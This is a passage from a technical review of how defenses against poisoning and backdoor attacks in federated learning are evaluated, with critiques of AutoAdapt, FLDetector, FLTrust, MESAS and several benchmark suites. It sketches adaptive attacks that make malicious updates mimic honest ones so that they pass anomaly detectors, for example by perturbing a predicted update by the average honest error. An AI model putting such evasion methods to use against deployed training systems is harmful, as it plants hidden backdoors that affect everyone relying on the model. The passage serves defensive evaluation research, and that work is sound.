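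Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, propose a method called AutoAdapt that removes the need to choose α. The attacker first trains a few honest models and records the range of each value that the defense checks. Two models are enough to define a range, though the attacker has to measure it again every round. Each end of the range becomes a constraint h ≤ 0, and its weight μ in training follows the rule

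μ ← μ + a · h if h ≥ 0, and μ ← 0 otherwise

where a is a positive constant. Suppose honest models are between 0.02 and 0.05 from the shared model in cosine distance, and the malicious one is at 0.09. It violates the upper limit by 0.04, so the weight on that limit grows until the model is back inside the range. The weight then returns to zero, and training concentrates on the backdoor again.

AutoAdapt was tested on CIFAR-10 with 9 of 20 clients malicious. Keeping one distance within range for the whole model took 4 to 7 training batches. Constraining two distances in each of seven layers, for a total of 28 constraints, took two to four passes over the data. Two constraints were still slightly violated at the end. The backdoor nevertheless worked 100% of the time in the combined model. AutoAdapt reportedly makes testing a defense about 15 times faster.

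AutoAdapt automates the balancing, but a person still has to express the defense as something that training can minimize, which Krauß and colleagues admit can be very hard. AutoAdapt therefore doesn't refute Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

Testing against an adaptive attacker is hardest when the defense contains a step with no useful gradient. One of MESAS's checks counts how many parameters increased during training. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show ordinary training how to improve it. Krauß and Dmitrienko see this as an advantage of MESAS, but it stops only an attacker who optimizes against the count directly. Fenaux and colleagues recommend a substitute score in such cases, and a smooth approximation of the count would be an obvious candidate. A designer who relies on such a step should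 report an attack that used a substitute.

### The search budget and the controls

A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defense if the attacker searched hard. A paper should state how many settings the attacker tried, how many training steps each attempt had, and how many times the search restarted from a different point. Reporting the damage at several search budgets also helps. If doubling the budget still increases the damage, the search stopped too soon, and the published figure overstates the defense's robustness. The search should also cover the attack's loss function, optimizer and step size, because the best choices may differ between defenses.

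The attack also has to work when there is no defense. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's default setup, with 9 of 20 clients malicious, the backdoor worked 42.9% of the time under plain averaging, below the 60% they count as success. MESAS reduced it to 1.9%, but that is little evidence of how MESAS handles a successful attack. When they poisoned 30% of the malicious clients' data instead of 10%, the backdoor reached 62.0% without a defense and 2.0% with MESAS, which is better evidence.

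Fenaux and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 include this control. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients, out of 20, that broke each defense, and the attack success rate with that many malicious clients and with eight. Median of means averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of the averages. Clipped fine-tuning, their own method, retrains the shared model on a small clean dataset to erase backdoors.

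| Defense | Clients needed | Success rate | Success rate with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Clipped fine-tuning | 1 | 87.5% | 98.7% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 98.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

The first row shows that one client was enough without any defense, so needing two to break median of means or FLAME is a small improvement. FLAME counts as broken with two clients under Fenaux and colleagues' 50% threshold, but it would not under Krauß and Dmitrienko's 60% threshold.

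The paper's introduction claims attacks that break 13 defenses, but the researchers ran attacks against only seven. They didn't test two combined defenses because they had already broken one component of each. For four others, including MASA, they designed attacks but left the experiments to future work. They expected these attacks to succeed because the defenses resemble Krum and Multi-Metrics. The prediction is reasonable, but a defense shouldn't count as broken until somebody has run the attack.

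An evaluation should report the result of the most damaging of all the attacks tried, including standard ones. An attack designed for a particular defense can be weaker than a general one, as in the FLTrust example below.

### The FLDetector case

Khan and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on FLDetector, which scores clients by how far their updates are from its predictions. A malicious client computes the server's prediction for it and adds a perturbation P:

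malicious update = predicted update + P

The length of P is the average prediction error over all clients. If five honest clients have errors of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each malicious client deviates from its prediction by 4, the middle of the honest range. The malicious clients' scores then give FLDetector no basis for putting them in the suspicious group. Since each prediction starts from the client's own previous update, perturbations in the same direction could also accumulate from round to round without raising the score. The attacker needs to know every client's prediction error, which it can work out here because it sees every update.

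The table compares the results when 20% of clients were malicious with those from the earlier test on slightly noisy data. In the earlier test, FLDetector removed no honest clients on any dataset.

| Dataset | Missed, noisy data | Adaptive attack, FedSGD | Adaptive attack, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 100% missed, 45% wrongly removed | 100% missed, 1% wrongly removed |
| FashionMNIST | 0% | 30% missed, 62% wrongly removed | 100% missed, 6% wrongly removed |
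| CIFAR-10 | Not tested | 33% missed, 35% wrongly removed | 67% missed, 17% wrongly removed |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 100% missed, none wrongly removed | 100% missed, none wrongly removed |

The best evidence that the adaptive design matters comes from MNIST and FashionMNIST, where FLDetector had previously caught every attacker. The FEMNIST results don't show whether it matters, because the new attack had no room to improve on the earlier result. Khan and colleagues don't report the noisy-data test for CIFAR-10, so no comparison is possible for that dataset.

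They write that the attack left some malicious clients undetected in every case except one, but their results contain two exceptions, both on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, at 5% and 10% malicious clients. The discrepancy doesn't change the overall conclusion, but the exceptions show that the attack could fail completely when there were few attackers.

Some of the miss rates must be averages over several runs. With 10 malicious clients among 100, missing 67% in a single run would mean missing 6.7 clients. On CIFAR-10 with FedAvg, the rate is the same 67% at 10%, 15% and 20% malicious clients. Three runs would give this average if FLDetector missed every malicious client in two of them and none in the third. If so, detection was all-or-nothing in each run, and the individual results would be more informative than the average.

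The biggest gap is that Khan and colleagues report only detection errors for this attack, not the model's accuracy. A malicious client that behaved honestly would also escape detection but do no harm, so the error rates don't show whether P was large enough, or pointed in the right direction, to damage the model.

The attack could cause damage by making FLDetector remove honest clients, which can raise the malicious share of those that remain. On MNIST with FedSGD, FLDetector removed 45% of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones, leaving 44 honest clients and raising the malicious share from 20% to 31%. On FashionMNIST, it removed most of the malicious clients as well as honest ones, and the malicious share fell to about 16%. Only the final accuracy could show how much these changes mattered.

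### Defenses that passed their designers' tests

In an early test, norm clipping held off backdoors from Sun and colleagues' attacker, which knew the clipping threshold and kept its updates within it. Fenaux and colleagues' attacker also stayed within the threshold, but controlling one client in 20 was enough to plant a backdoor that worked 90.5% of the time. They say this was true of any threshold that still let the model learn properly. The two studies' results may differ partly because of the amount of poison. One client in 20 supplies 5% of all updates on average, 500 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

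The FLTrust paper also reported that the defense withstood adaptive attacks. Krauß and Dmitrienko later tested it against backdoors on CIFAR-10, with nine of the 20 clients malicious and the data spread evenly among clients.

| Attack | Backdoor, plain averaging | Backdoor, FLTrust | Accuracy, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 42.9% | 23.1% | 63.5% |
| More poisoned data | 62.0% | 49.7% | 63.8% |
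| Updates kept at honest lengths | 83.7% | 74.7% | 55.2% |

The last attack imitates the Euclidean distances of honest models, so it doesn't target FLTrust's cosine score specifically. It also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by about 8 points, which an operator might notice. Krauß and Dmitrienko then designed an attack for FLTrust, making the last layer of the malicious model resemble an honest one. FLTrust gave the malicious updates more weight than the honest ones and ignored seven of the eleven honest clients completely, but the backdoor hardly worked. FLTrust would have looked safe if they had reported only this attack, or broken if they had reported only the trust scores.

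MESAS is harder to judge. It checks six properties of each client's model, both for the whole model and for each layer:

- the angle and the distance from the shared model
- the number of parameters that increased
- the variance of the parameters
- the largest and the smallest change

It then uses statistical tests to check for suspicious values, removes the smaller group of clients, and repeats the process until nothing looks suspicious.

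Krauß and Dmitrienko attacked their own defense, MESAS. They imitated honest values of four of the properties MESAS checks at once, but the variance and the count still exposed the attack. In a few experiments they also matched the variance, which greatly reduced accuracy, but they never matched the count too. This is a more serious effort than many designers make. However, their main results table omits this attack. It covers attacks that change one or two things, such as the amount of poisoned data or the distance from honest models, and most of these attacks were chosen to defeat other defenses. They also conclude that MESAS is robust against nine poisoning attacks by a strong adaptive attacker, but the table comparing those nine attacks is explicitly for a non-adaptive attacker.

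The attacker in MESAS's own evaluation also didn't see the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues expect that an attacker who does could defeat MESAS in much the same way as Multi-Metrics, but they couldn't test this because the code isn't public. AutoAdapt, from the same research group as MESAS, would suit such a test, but matching six properties in seven layers would take 84 constraints, three times as many as in its largest experiment described above. So far, the evidence for MESAS's robustness comes from its developers.

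Fenaux and colleagues propose a defense that combines a filter, meant to catch large deviations, with clipped fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, meant to erase small ones. With eight malicious clients among 20, the adaptive backdoor worked 13.7% of the time when the filter was FLAME, 26.9% with Krum and 35.5% with Multi-Metrics. The combination with norm clipping failed with four malicious clients, and the one with median of means failed with two.

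The paper calls the three successful versions of the defense "undefeated", but an attack that works on a third of triggered inputs could still be useful to a criminal. Accuracy was also between 74.9% and 79.6%, against 84.6% for the undefended model under attack. The paper argues that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the combination of filter and fine-tuning, because success depends on how far the malicious update lies from the honest ones. That assumes all backdoors at the same distance are equally easy to erase. An attacker could simulate the fine-tuning on its own data and look for a backdoor that survives it.

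### Is it fair to assume that the attacker knows the defense?

Fenaux and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing it with cryptography, where designers plan for a very powerful attacker. The worst case includes every weaker attacker, so one test covers many situations. Secrecy also gives weak protection when the common defenses are all published, since an attacker who doesn't know which one the server uses could prepare an attack that gets past several of them.

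The comparison with cryptography is limited, however, because cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the algorithm but not the users' secret key. Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the algorithm, its settings and every honest update before sending a malicious one, so the server can keep almost nothing secret. In a system with millions of phones, reading every update in a round would probably require control of the server, and an attacker with that control could change the model directly.

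Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that much of the literature assumes unrealistic attackers, but their own attackers also adapt to the defense. In their data poisoning attack, the malicious clients adjust the amount of mislabeled data so that the resulting update gets past the server's aggregation rule. In their model poisoning attack, the clients train the model to make more errors and then adjust the length of the update for the same purpose. Shejwalkar and colleagues object mainly to assumptions about how many clients the attacker controls and how much it sees of other clients' data. They share the assumption that the attacker knows the aggregation rule.

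A test should therefore always assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, and then vary the attacker's other knowledge one kind at a time. In the calculation for Krum, a single malicious client could make a harmful push only if it could see the honest updates. A defense that fails only when the attacker sees those updates may be good enough where they stay private, and the test shows the operator what has to stay secret. If the server makes random choices, such as how bucketing groups the updates, the attacker should know that the server shuffles them but not the order, provided that the real server draws the order after all the updates have arrived.

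## Which measurements should be reported?

One training run produces an accuracy for every round, client and class, and a benchmark repeats the run for many attacks and defenses. A paper can report only a few of these numbers, and the way it summarizes them can change which defense looks best.

### The average attack and the worst attack

Suppose a model protected by defense A has accuracies of 80%, 80% and 20% under three attacks, while defense B gives 55% under each. A has the higher average, at 60% compared with 55%. But an attacker who can choose will use the third attack against A, so A's worst case is 20%, while B's is 55%. The average would be a fair summary if attackers picked their methods at random. It also depends on which attacks the researcher includes. Three more attacks that leave A at 80% would raise its average to 70% without making it any safer.

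Zhang and colleagues publish their defense results only as averages over attacks, so readers can't find the worst case. The worst case can't be far below a very high average, such as the 97.6% accuracy that DnC reached with FedOpt and evenly spread MNIST data. But with FedSGD and unevenly spread data, DnC averaged 66.1%. Every run might have ended near 66%, or one attack might have reduced the model to guessing while the others left it at about 73%.

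The paper's averages for each defense also seem to include a run without any attack. The paper summarizes the same experiments once by attack and once by defense, so the overall means should agree. For unevenly split MNIST with FedSGD, the mean over the 17 defenses and plain averaging is 52.1%. The mean over the eight attacks is only 46.6%, but it rises to 51.8% if the run without an attack is counted as a ninth. With evenly split data, the same adjustment makes the two means match exactly, at 77.9%. If this is right, the published averages make the defenses look better than they were under attack, in one setting by about 5 points.

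In *ByzFL*, González and colleagues report the worst case instead. For each attack, the software records the highest test accuracy the model reached during training, then takes the lowest of these values. In their example, the trimmed mean did well against an optimized version of ALIE but worse against two other attacks, and the measure reflects the worse results. The measure covers only the attacks the user listed, so worst cases from papers with different lists aren't comparable.

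In their tests, Shejwalkar and colleagues used the highest accuracy reached during training. This measure hides any later collapse, so researchers should also report the accuracy at the end of training.

### Scores that combine two measurements

For backdoors and other targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy and attack success rate in a score called Targeted Defense Robustness (TDR):

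TDR = accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack + 1 − attack success rate

The ideal score is 2. A defense that preserves all of the model's accuracy but lets the backdoor work 25% of the time scores 1 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.75. A defense that loses a quarter of the accuracy but blocks the backdoor completely gets the same score, 0.75 + 1 − 0 = 1.75. The formula treats losing one percent of the model's accuracy as equivalent to a one-percentage-point increase in attack success, but which outcome is worse depends on the application.

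Only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached scores of about 1.75 in the experiments. Multi-Krum's overall score doesn't show how much its results differed between datasets. Its average attack success rate was 32.5% on MNIST and 8.6% on CIFAR-10. Dividing its accuracies by the average accuracies without an attack gives scores of about 1.65 on MNIST and 1.87 on CIFAR-10.

The formula also doesn't specify whether "accuracy without attack" is that of the defended model or of a model trained with plain averaging. If it is that of the defended model, a useless defense can get a perfect score of 2. For example, a model that answers "cat" to everything loses no accuracy under attack, and no trigger changes its answer, so it gets a perfect score unless "cat" is the attacker's target label.

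Their score for attacks has a similar flaw. It adds the attack success rate to the share of accuracy that remains, so an attack that does nothing scores 1, and so does one that halves the model's accuracy and succeeds half the time. Reporting accuracy and attack success rate in separate columns avoids these problems and takes hardly any more space.

### The last round

Many papers report the attack success rate only in the last round. When the server selects clients at random, this number depends partly on luck. If one of 100 clients is malicious and the server selects ten per round, there is a 35% chance that the malicious client wasn't selected in any of the last ten rounds. The backdoor may then have faded by the last round, although it might have worked well a little earlier.

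Chen and colleagues propose averaging over the last 10% of rounds, which is 200 rounds for their image models and 50 for text and tabular data. For backdoor attacks, TFLlib reports the average success rate in these rounds and how much it varies. It reports the same two measurements for accuracy on the main task and, with untargeted attacks, for the accuracy lost. In their experiments, the success rates of some attacks were high on average but fluctuated a lot, especially on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and the two tabular datasets.

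The measure of fluctuation is called a variance, but its formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation. If a success rate alternates between 40% and 80%, its standard deviation is 0.2 and its variance is 0.04. A reader who mistook 0.2 for the variance would take its square root and conclude that the rate typically strayed 45 points from its average, instead of 20. The printed formula for the average success rate also adds up 51 rounds but divides by 50 when training lasts 500 rounds, so a backdoor that always worked would score 102%. The code may well be correct despite these errors in the printed formulas.

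An average over the last rounds can still hide a short spike. A backdoor that works perfectly in two of 200 rounds and never in the others has an average success rate of 1%, but a company that released the model after one of those two rounds would be distributing a working backdoor. The highest success rate in the same window shows whether this could happen.

### After the attack ends

A backdoor can persist after the attack that planted it ends. This matters most for systems that keep training, such as a phone keyboard. If a company stops training when the attack stops, the relevant measurement is the success rate at that moment. TFLlib doesn't measure persistence, so it can't show how quickly honest training would erase a backdoor.

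Dao and colleagues count the rounds in which the trigger still works more than half the time. This count depends on both how strong the backdoor was at first and how fast it fades, so it can't measure either one separately. Suppose honest training halves the success rate every 100 rounds. A backdoor that starts at 100% stays above 50% for 100 rounds, but one that starts at 60% does so for only 26, even though both fade at the same rate.

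A better report would give the backdoor's success rate when the attack ends and again after, say, 50, 100 and 300 rounds of honest training. It should also state the learning rates in those rounds, because a backdoor may seem persistent only because the model has almost stopped changing. If the backdoor still works after 300 rounds, the report should say that it lasted "at least 300 rounds" instead of 300.

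### Which clients and classes lose accuracy

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how an attack affects individual clients. Khan and colleagues tested a FEMNIST model, defended by the trimmed mean, on each client's own data. Without an attack, its overall accuracy was 82%, and the clients' accuracies were spread around that figure. Under the Fang attack, overall accuracy fell to 66%, and most clients were below that. A minority of clients with high accuracy or a lot of data can raise the overall figure above what most clients get.

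Some of the spread in accuracy between clients is due to chance. If a client has a true accuracy of 82% and is tested on 20 images, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of almost 9 percentage points. Researchers can reduce the effect of chance by testing each client on more images, or by reporting the average accuracy of the worst tenth of clients instead of the accuracy of the single worst one. Reporting how much accuracy each client lost because of the attack is also useful. Khan and colleagues plot the clients in order of accuracy, which shows the spread but not whether the clients with the lowest accuracy before the attack lost the most.

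FedRecover was also tested on individual FEMNIST clients. When the server wrongly kept half of the malicious clients and removed half of the honest ones, every client's accuracy ended up below 66%, the overall accuracy of the poisoned model. Overall accuracy would have revealed this failure too. Results for individual clients are most useful when overall accuracy looks acceptable.

Accuracy on individual classes can likewise change how a defense is judged. Khan and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 after removing 90% of the images from every class except class 0. They again defended against the Fang attack with the trimmed mean.

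| Measure | Without attack | Under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 48% | 29% |
| Mean accuracy per class | 52% | 27% | 48% |
| Accuracy on class 0 | 86.2% | 64.3% | 25% |

The test images must have been imbalanced too, because on a balanced test set the overall accuracy and the mean per class are the same. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, class 0 made up about 53% of it. The other nine classes then fell from an average of about 48% to 23%, but class 0 kept the overall figure high. (With these proportions, the overall accuracy under attack should be about 45%, not 48%, so the published figures don't fit together exactly.)

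Measured only by overall accuracy, the model looks safer with imbalanced data. The attack reduced overall accuracy by 20 points here, compared with 28 on the full, balanced dataset. The difference comes from class 0, whose accuracy fell from 75.8% to 17.3% in the balanced test. Anyone who cares about rare classes, such as a hospital looking for rare diseases, should use the mean per-class accuracy and the lowest class accuracy.

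### Mistakes by detectors

Some defenses identify and remove malicious clients. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients removed, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious clients missed. Papers should report both, since a defense can bring the first to zero by removing nobody or the second to zero by removing everybody.

Some papers instead report the share of removed clients that were malicious, which depends heavily on how many attackers there are. Suppose a detector's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, it removes 18 of them and 8 honest clients, so 69% of the removals are correct. If only one client is malicious, the same detector removes about ten honest clients on average, and only about 8% of the removals are correct.

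Researchers also need to state whether the rates apply to one round or to all of training. If removal is permanent and mistakes are independent, even a 2% false positive rate per round gives an honest client that takes part in 100 rounds an 87% chance of being removed at some point. In practice, the detector probably makes repeated mistakes on clients with unusual data, so researchers should also check which honest clients it removes.

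Papers also need to report the model's accuracy, which was missing from Khan and colleagues' results for their adaptive attack on FLDetector.

### The price of a defense

Most rounds in a real system may contain no attack at all, so how much a defense reduces accuracy in ordinary training matters as much as how much accuracy it preserves under attack. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy without an attack only as an average over the aggregation rules, 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10, so readers can't tell which defenses harm normal training.

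An operator can use the results for each defense to work out whether it is worth using. In the earlier example, plain averaging reached 80% accuracy without an attack, and the defended model reached 74% without an attack and 71% with one. Suppose the attack would cut plain averaging to 31%. The defense then lowers accuracy by 6 points when there is no attack and raises it by 40 points when there is one, so it improves expected accuracy if the chance of an attack is above 6/46, or about 13%. An operator who can't tolerate a single failure might use the defense even if an attack is much less likely than that.

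Defenses also take computing time. On MNIST with LeNet-5, a small network, Zhang and colleagues found that Krum, Multi-Krum, the median, the geometric median and Bulyan took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long, FoolsGold 1,634 times and DeepSight 1.71 million times. DeepSight is slow partly because it runs the clients' models on up to 20,000 random inputs.

These ratios are hard to interpret without a time in seconds. If plain averaging takes a tenth of a millisecond, 53 times as long is about 5 milliseconds, which is negligible, while DeepSight takes almost three minutes per round. The ratios also change with scale. Going from 50 clients per round to 5,000 multiplies the median's computation by about 100 but Krum's by about 10,000, because Krum compares every pair of updates. A paper should therefore report seconds per round, the hardware, the number of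 clients and the size of the model.

Storage also grows with model size. FedRecover needed 200 GB for an MNIST experiment because it saved every client's update over 1,000 rounds. With 100 clients and four bytes per number, that is about 500,000 numbers per update. A ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, so the same records would take about 4.4 TB.

### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

The random seed can determine the data split, the initial model, which clients are malicious and which clients the server selects. A single run can't show how much the result depends on the seed.

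The main benchmark papers give little information about variation between runs. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues mention repeated runs or confidence intervals. Khan and colleagues list learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of clients for each dataset, but no number of repetitions. González and colleagues define their worst-case accuracy but don't specify how to combine several runs. The fluctuation that TFLlib reports doesn't measure variation between runs, because it compares rounds within one run, which share the same data split and nearly the same model.

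Allouah, Gupta and colleagues did repeat their runs, and their results for Krum with bucketing show what a single run can miss. The usual 95% confidence interval for five runs is the mean plus or minus 2.78 · s/√5, where s is the standard deviation. For the 56% average and 19-point standard deviation mentioned earlier, the interval is about 32% to 80%, which is too wide to tell us much about whether the defense works. The formula is also only rough when runs either succeed or collapse, and in that case a paper should print all five results.

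Repeated runs also reduce the bias that comes from reporting the lowest of many results. Suppose each of eight attacks would leave the model at 70% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. With one run per attack, the lowest of the eight results will average about 63%. With five runs averaged per attack, the lowest average will be about 67%.

Researchers can compare two defenses more precisely with the same number of runs by using the same seeds for both. The table shows invented accuracies for two defenses.

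| Seed | Defense A | Defense B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 65% | 3 |
| 2 | 71% | 73% | 2 |
| 3 | 55% | 59% | 4 |
| 4 | 68% | 70% | 2 |
| 5 | 59% | 63% | 4 |
| Mean | 63% | 66% | 3 |

Some seeds are harder than others for both defenses, but B does better on every seed. The 95% interval for the paired differences is about 1.8 to 4.2 points. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give an interval of about −6 to 12 points, which is too wide to show which defense is better.

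A defense that draws random numbers, as DnC does when it picks a subset of parameters, can break the pairing by changing every later draw from the same generator, including the draws the server uses to select clients. The software should therefore use separate random number generators for client selection, training and the defense.

Comparing many defenses can produce false positives. Seventeen defenses make 136 pairs, so if all of them were equally good, testing every pair at a 5% error rate would produce about seven "significant" differences. Researchers can correct for this or choose a few comparisons in advance.

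Running Zhang and colleagues' 2,040 settings five times each would take 10,200 runs. It would take less compute to run every setting once and then repeat, with new seeds, only those that support the paper's conclusions.

The table lists what a paper should report.

| Measurement | What to report |
|---|---|
| Untargeted attacks | Accuracy under each attack, and the lowest of these |
| Backdoors | Attack success rate and main-task accuracy in separate columns |
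| End of training | Mean, standard deviation and worst value over the last 10% of rounds |
| Persistence | Success rate when the attack ends and at fixed times afterward |
| Clients and classes | Mean per class, lowest class, and average of the worst tenth of clients |
| Detection | False positive and false negative rates, per round and over all of training |
| No attack | Accuracy of each defense and of plain averaging |
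| Cost | Seconds per round, storage and extra communication, with the number of clients and model size |
| Uncertainty | Number of seeds, 95% intervals, and paired differences for the main comparisons |

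## What do the shared benchmark suites contain?

Shared benchmark software lets researchers test defenses with the same attack code, data split and training loop. This removes some of the reasons results differ between papers, but each suite has its own defaults, so results can differ between suites for the same reasons.

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had tested defenses in too few settings, and released Blades, software for testing them in many. Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) built FedSecurity, which adds attacks and defenses to FedML, an existing federated learning library, so that users don't have to write the training code themselves. Zhang and colleagues built FLPoison to test defenses against both data poisoning and model poisoning, because most papers test against only one. González and colleagues built ByzFL to replace the custom code behind most published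 results. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to standardize backdoor tests, and Chen and colleagues built TFLlib to measure attacks under more realistic conditions.

| Suite | Made at | Attacks | Defenses | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blades | Uppsala University and others | 6 untargeted | 6 | Phone motion sensors, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| FedSecurity | University of California, Irvine, the company TensorOpera and others | 6 poisoning, 3 that reconstruct private data | 17 | Datasets in FedML, also language models |
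| FLPoison | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and others | 8 model poisoning, 7 label flipping or backdoor | 17 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| ByzFL | EPFL in Lausanne and others | 6 untargeted | 10, plus 4 that prepare the updates first | MNIST in the published examples |
| BackFed | VinUniversity in Hanoi and others | 14 backdoor | 17 | CIFAR-10, MNIST, Tiny-ImageNet, FEMNIST, tweets, Reddit comments |
| TFLlib | Zhejiang University and others | 6 backdoor, 9 untargeted | None in its experiments | Two image, two text and two tabular datasets |

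Blades and ByzFL include no backdoor attacks, and BackFed includes no untargeted attacks. A researcher testing a defense against both needs FLPoison or a combination of suites.

FedSecurity also covers both, but its untargeted attacks are simple. A malicious client can send a model with all weights set to zero, a model with random weights, or the reverse of its honest update. If one of ten clients reverses its update and the other nine send similar honest updates, the average still points in the right direction at about 80% of its normal length, so training slows only a little even without a defense. FedSecurity doesn't include ALIE, inner product manipulation or Min-Max, so a defense that does well on its attacks may still fail against malicious updates that resemble honest ones.

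### Setting up an experiment

In Blades, the user lists the values to try in a text file, and the software runs every combination. This makes it easy to test an attack at several strengths, but it can waste computing time. Li and colleagues' example combines two numbers of malicious clients (zero or five), two aggregation rules (mean or median) and three attack settings (label flipping, or inner product manipulation at a strength of 0.1 or 100), for 12 runs. The attack makes no difference when there are no malicious clients, so six of the 12 runs cover only two distinct settings.

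To add a new attack to Blades, the user writes code that runs at a fixed point in the round. Label flipping changes the labels just before a client processes a batch. An attack that needs the honest updates runs in the central program after all the clients have finished, so the simulated clients need not exchange messages and can't deadlock. Li and colleagues' sample code for ALIE adds one standard deviation to the mean, although their text describes calculating the number of standard deviations, z, from the normal distribution. The damage depends heavily on z, so users should check which version they are running.

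ByzFL also takes a single settings file. The sample file lists two aggregation rules, two attacks, one to four malicious clients, three degrees of unevenness and three random seeds, making 144 runs. It fixes the number of honest clients at ten and adds malicious clients to these, so the malicious share rises from 9% to 29% while the amount of honest data stays the same. In simulations that instead turn 20 of 100 clients into attackers, the model also loses a fifth of its honest data, which accounts for some of the lost accuracy.

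ByzFL can split data with the Dirichlet partition or with gamma similarity, which gives a share γ of the data to clients at random and sorts the rest by label before dividing it among them. With ten clients and γ at 0.33, about 70% of a client's MNIST images would show the same digit.

Li and colleagues name extensibility as a design goal of Blades and show how to add an attack in a few lines, so it seems unfair of González and colleagues to write that Blades reproduces the experiments in its own paper but isn't meant to be extended. A clearer difference between Blades and ByzFL is that ByzFL's attacks and aggregation rules also work on plain lists of numbers, without any training. In one example, three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and a sign-flipping attacker sends (−4, −5, −6). The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest value in each position, returns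 (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), while the honest mean is (4, 5, 6). Anyone can check that by hand, which makes coding errors easier to find.

BackFed has separate modules for the server, the clients and the poisoning. Malicious clients can share resources such as triggers through a common store. The user can also limit the time for local training to test whether a slow attack would miss the server's deadline. This matters for IBA, whose malicious clients train their trigger generator until it reaches a set success rate, however long that takes.

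### Tuning attacks and defenses

ByzFL's Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM attacks are versions of ALIE and inner product manipulation that tune their strength automatically. They try a range of strengths on the current honest updates, run the server's aggregation rule on each candidate, and keep the strength that moves the result furthest from the honest mean.

In the earlier example with six honest clients and a mean of 0.22, the three malicious clients could all send −0.1, −0.2, −0.5 or −2. Against Krum, this search would choose −0.2, because Krum then returns −0.2, which is 0.42 from the honest mean. Against plain averaging, it would choose −2. The search therefore tests each defense at the most damaging strength in the range, whereas a single fixed strength might not be the most damaging one for every defense.

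The search has a weakness because it measures distance but ignores direction. If the honest mean is 1, a result of 3.5 counts as worse than −1, although only −1 moves the model backward.

González and colleagues don't describe a similar search for the defenses' settings. Their sample file gives both aggregation rules the same learning rate of 0.1 and the same clipping threshold of 2.0. Users who want to tune a defense have to try several values themselves. If they choose among those values using the same images they use to measure final accuracy, the result will look too good.

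ByzFL combines results over attacks using the worst-case accuracy described in the previous section. With the sample file, it measures accuracy every 50 steps of an 800-step run, so the "highest accuracy during training" is the best of about 16 measurements. A defense whose accuracy fluctuates has about 16 chances to record a high value.

### The defaults side by side

The table shows the settings in each suite's main experiments or, for FedSecurity and ByzFL, in the published examples.

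| Suite | Clients per round | Malicious clients | Uneven data | What attackers can see | What the server knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blades | All 30 or 60 | 0% to 40% | Dirichlet, or by person for the sensor data | Every honest update | Depends on the rule |
| FedSecurity | Set in FedML | One | Set in FedML | Every client's model | The number of malicious clients |
| FLPoison | All | Fixed share, varied in a separate test | Dirichlet, alpha 0.5 | Depends on the attack | f for some rules, clean data for FLTrust |
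| ByzFL | 60% | 1 to 4, added to 10 honest ones | Gamma similarity, 0.33 to 1 | Every honest update | The number of malicious clients |
| BackFed | 10 of 100 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST | 10% | Dirichlet, alpha 0.5, or by person | Only what malicious clients share | No clean data, but the number of malicious updates for Multi-Krum |
| TFLlib | 10 of 100 | 1% to 10% | Dirichlet, alpha 0.9, or by person | Other malicious clients' past updates | Nothing about attackers |

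In Blades, Li and colleagues have all clients take part in every round because a random selection could leave a round without an honest majority. If the server picked 10 of 60 clients at random and 24 of the 60 were malicious, about 36% of rounds would lack an honest majority. But a real server that selects clients at random has the same problem, so full participation hides a way the defense could fail.

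BackFed uses much larger populations for its natural datasets. The server selects 30 of 3,550 clients for FEMNIST, 100 of 83,293 for Reddit and 50 of 660,120 for the tweets. These numbers resemble a cross-device system, but the attacker still controls 10% of the clients, which would be about 66,000 accounts for the tweets. That percentage is a thousand times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider possible for model poisoning.

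The data held by the server also determines which defenses a suite can compare. FLPoison provides the clean dataset that FLTrust needs. Dao and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data, because they think collecting it would undermine the privacy federated learning is meant to protect. That assumption is reasonable for private messages but less so for road signs, which a company could photograph itself. A defense may therefore be missing from a ranking for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

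TFLlib's server uses plain averaging, so its experiments compare attacks and can't rank defenses. This makes some of its attacks an odd fit. The suite includes an attack tailored to the median, as well as the Fang attack and Min-Max, whose restraint only weakens them when there is no defense to get past. (Chen and colleagues count nine untargeted attacks, but their list has ten.)

TFLlib also simulates slow devices and bad connections. It gives each client two scores, where higher scores mean less local training and a greater chance of missing the round. The scores come from a normal distribution centered on 0 and cut off below 0 and above 1. In the practical setting, the distribution's second parameter is 0.1. The average score is about 0.25 if that is the variance, as the notation usually means, or about 0.08 if it is the standard deviation. Anyone recreating this setting from the paper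 would need to check the code.

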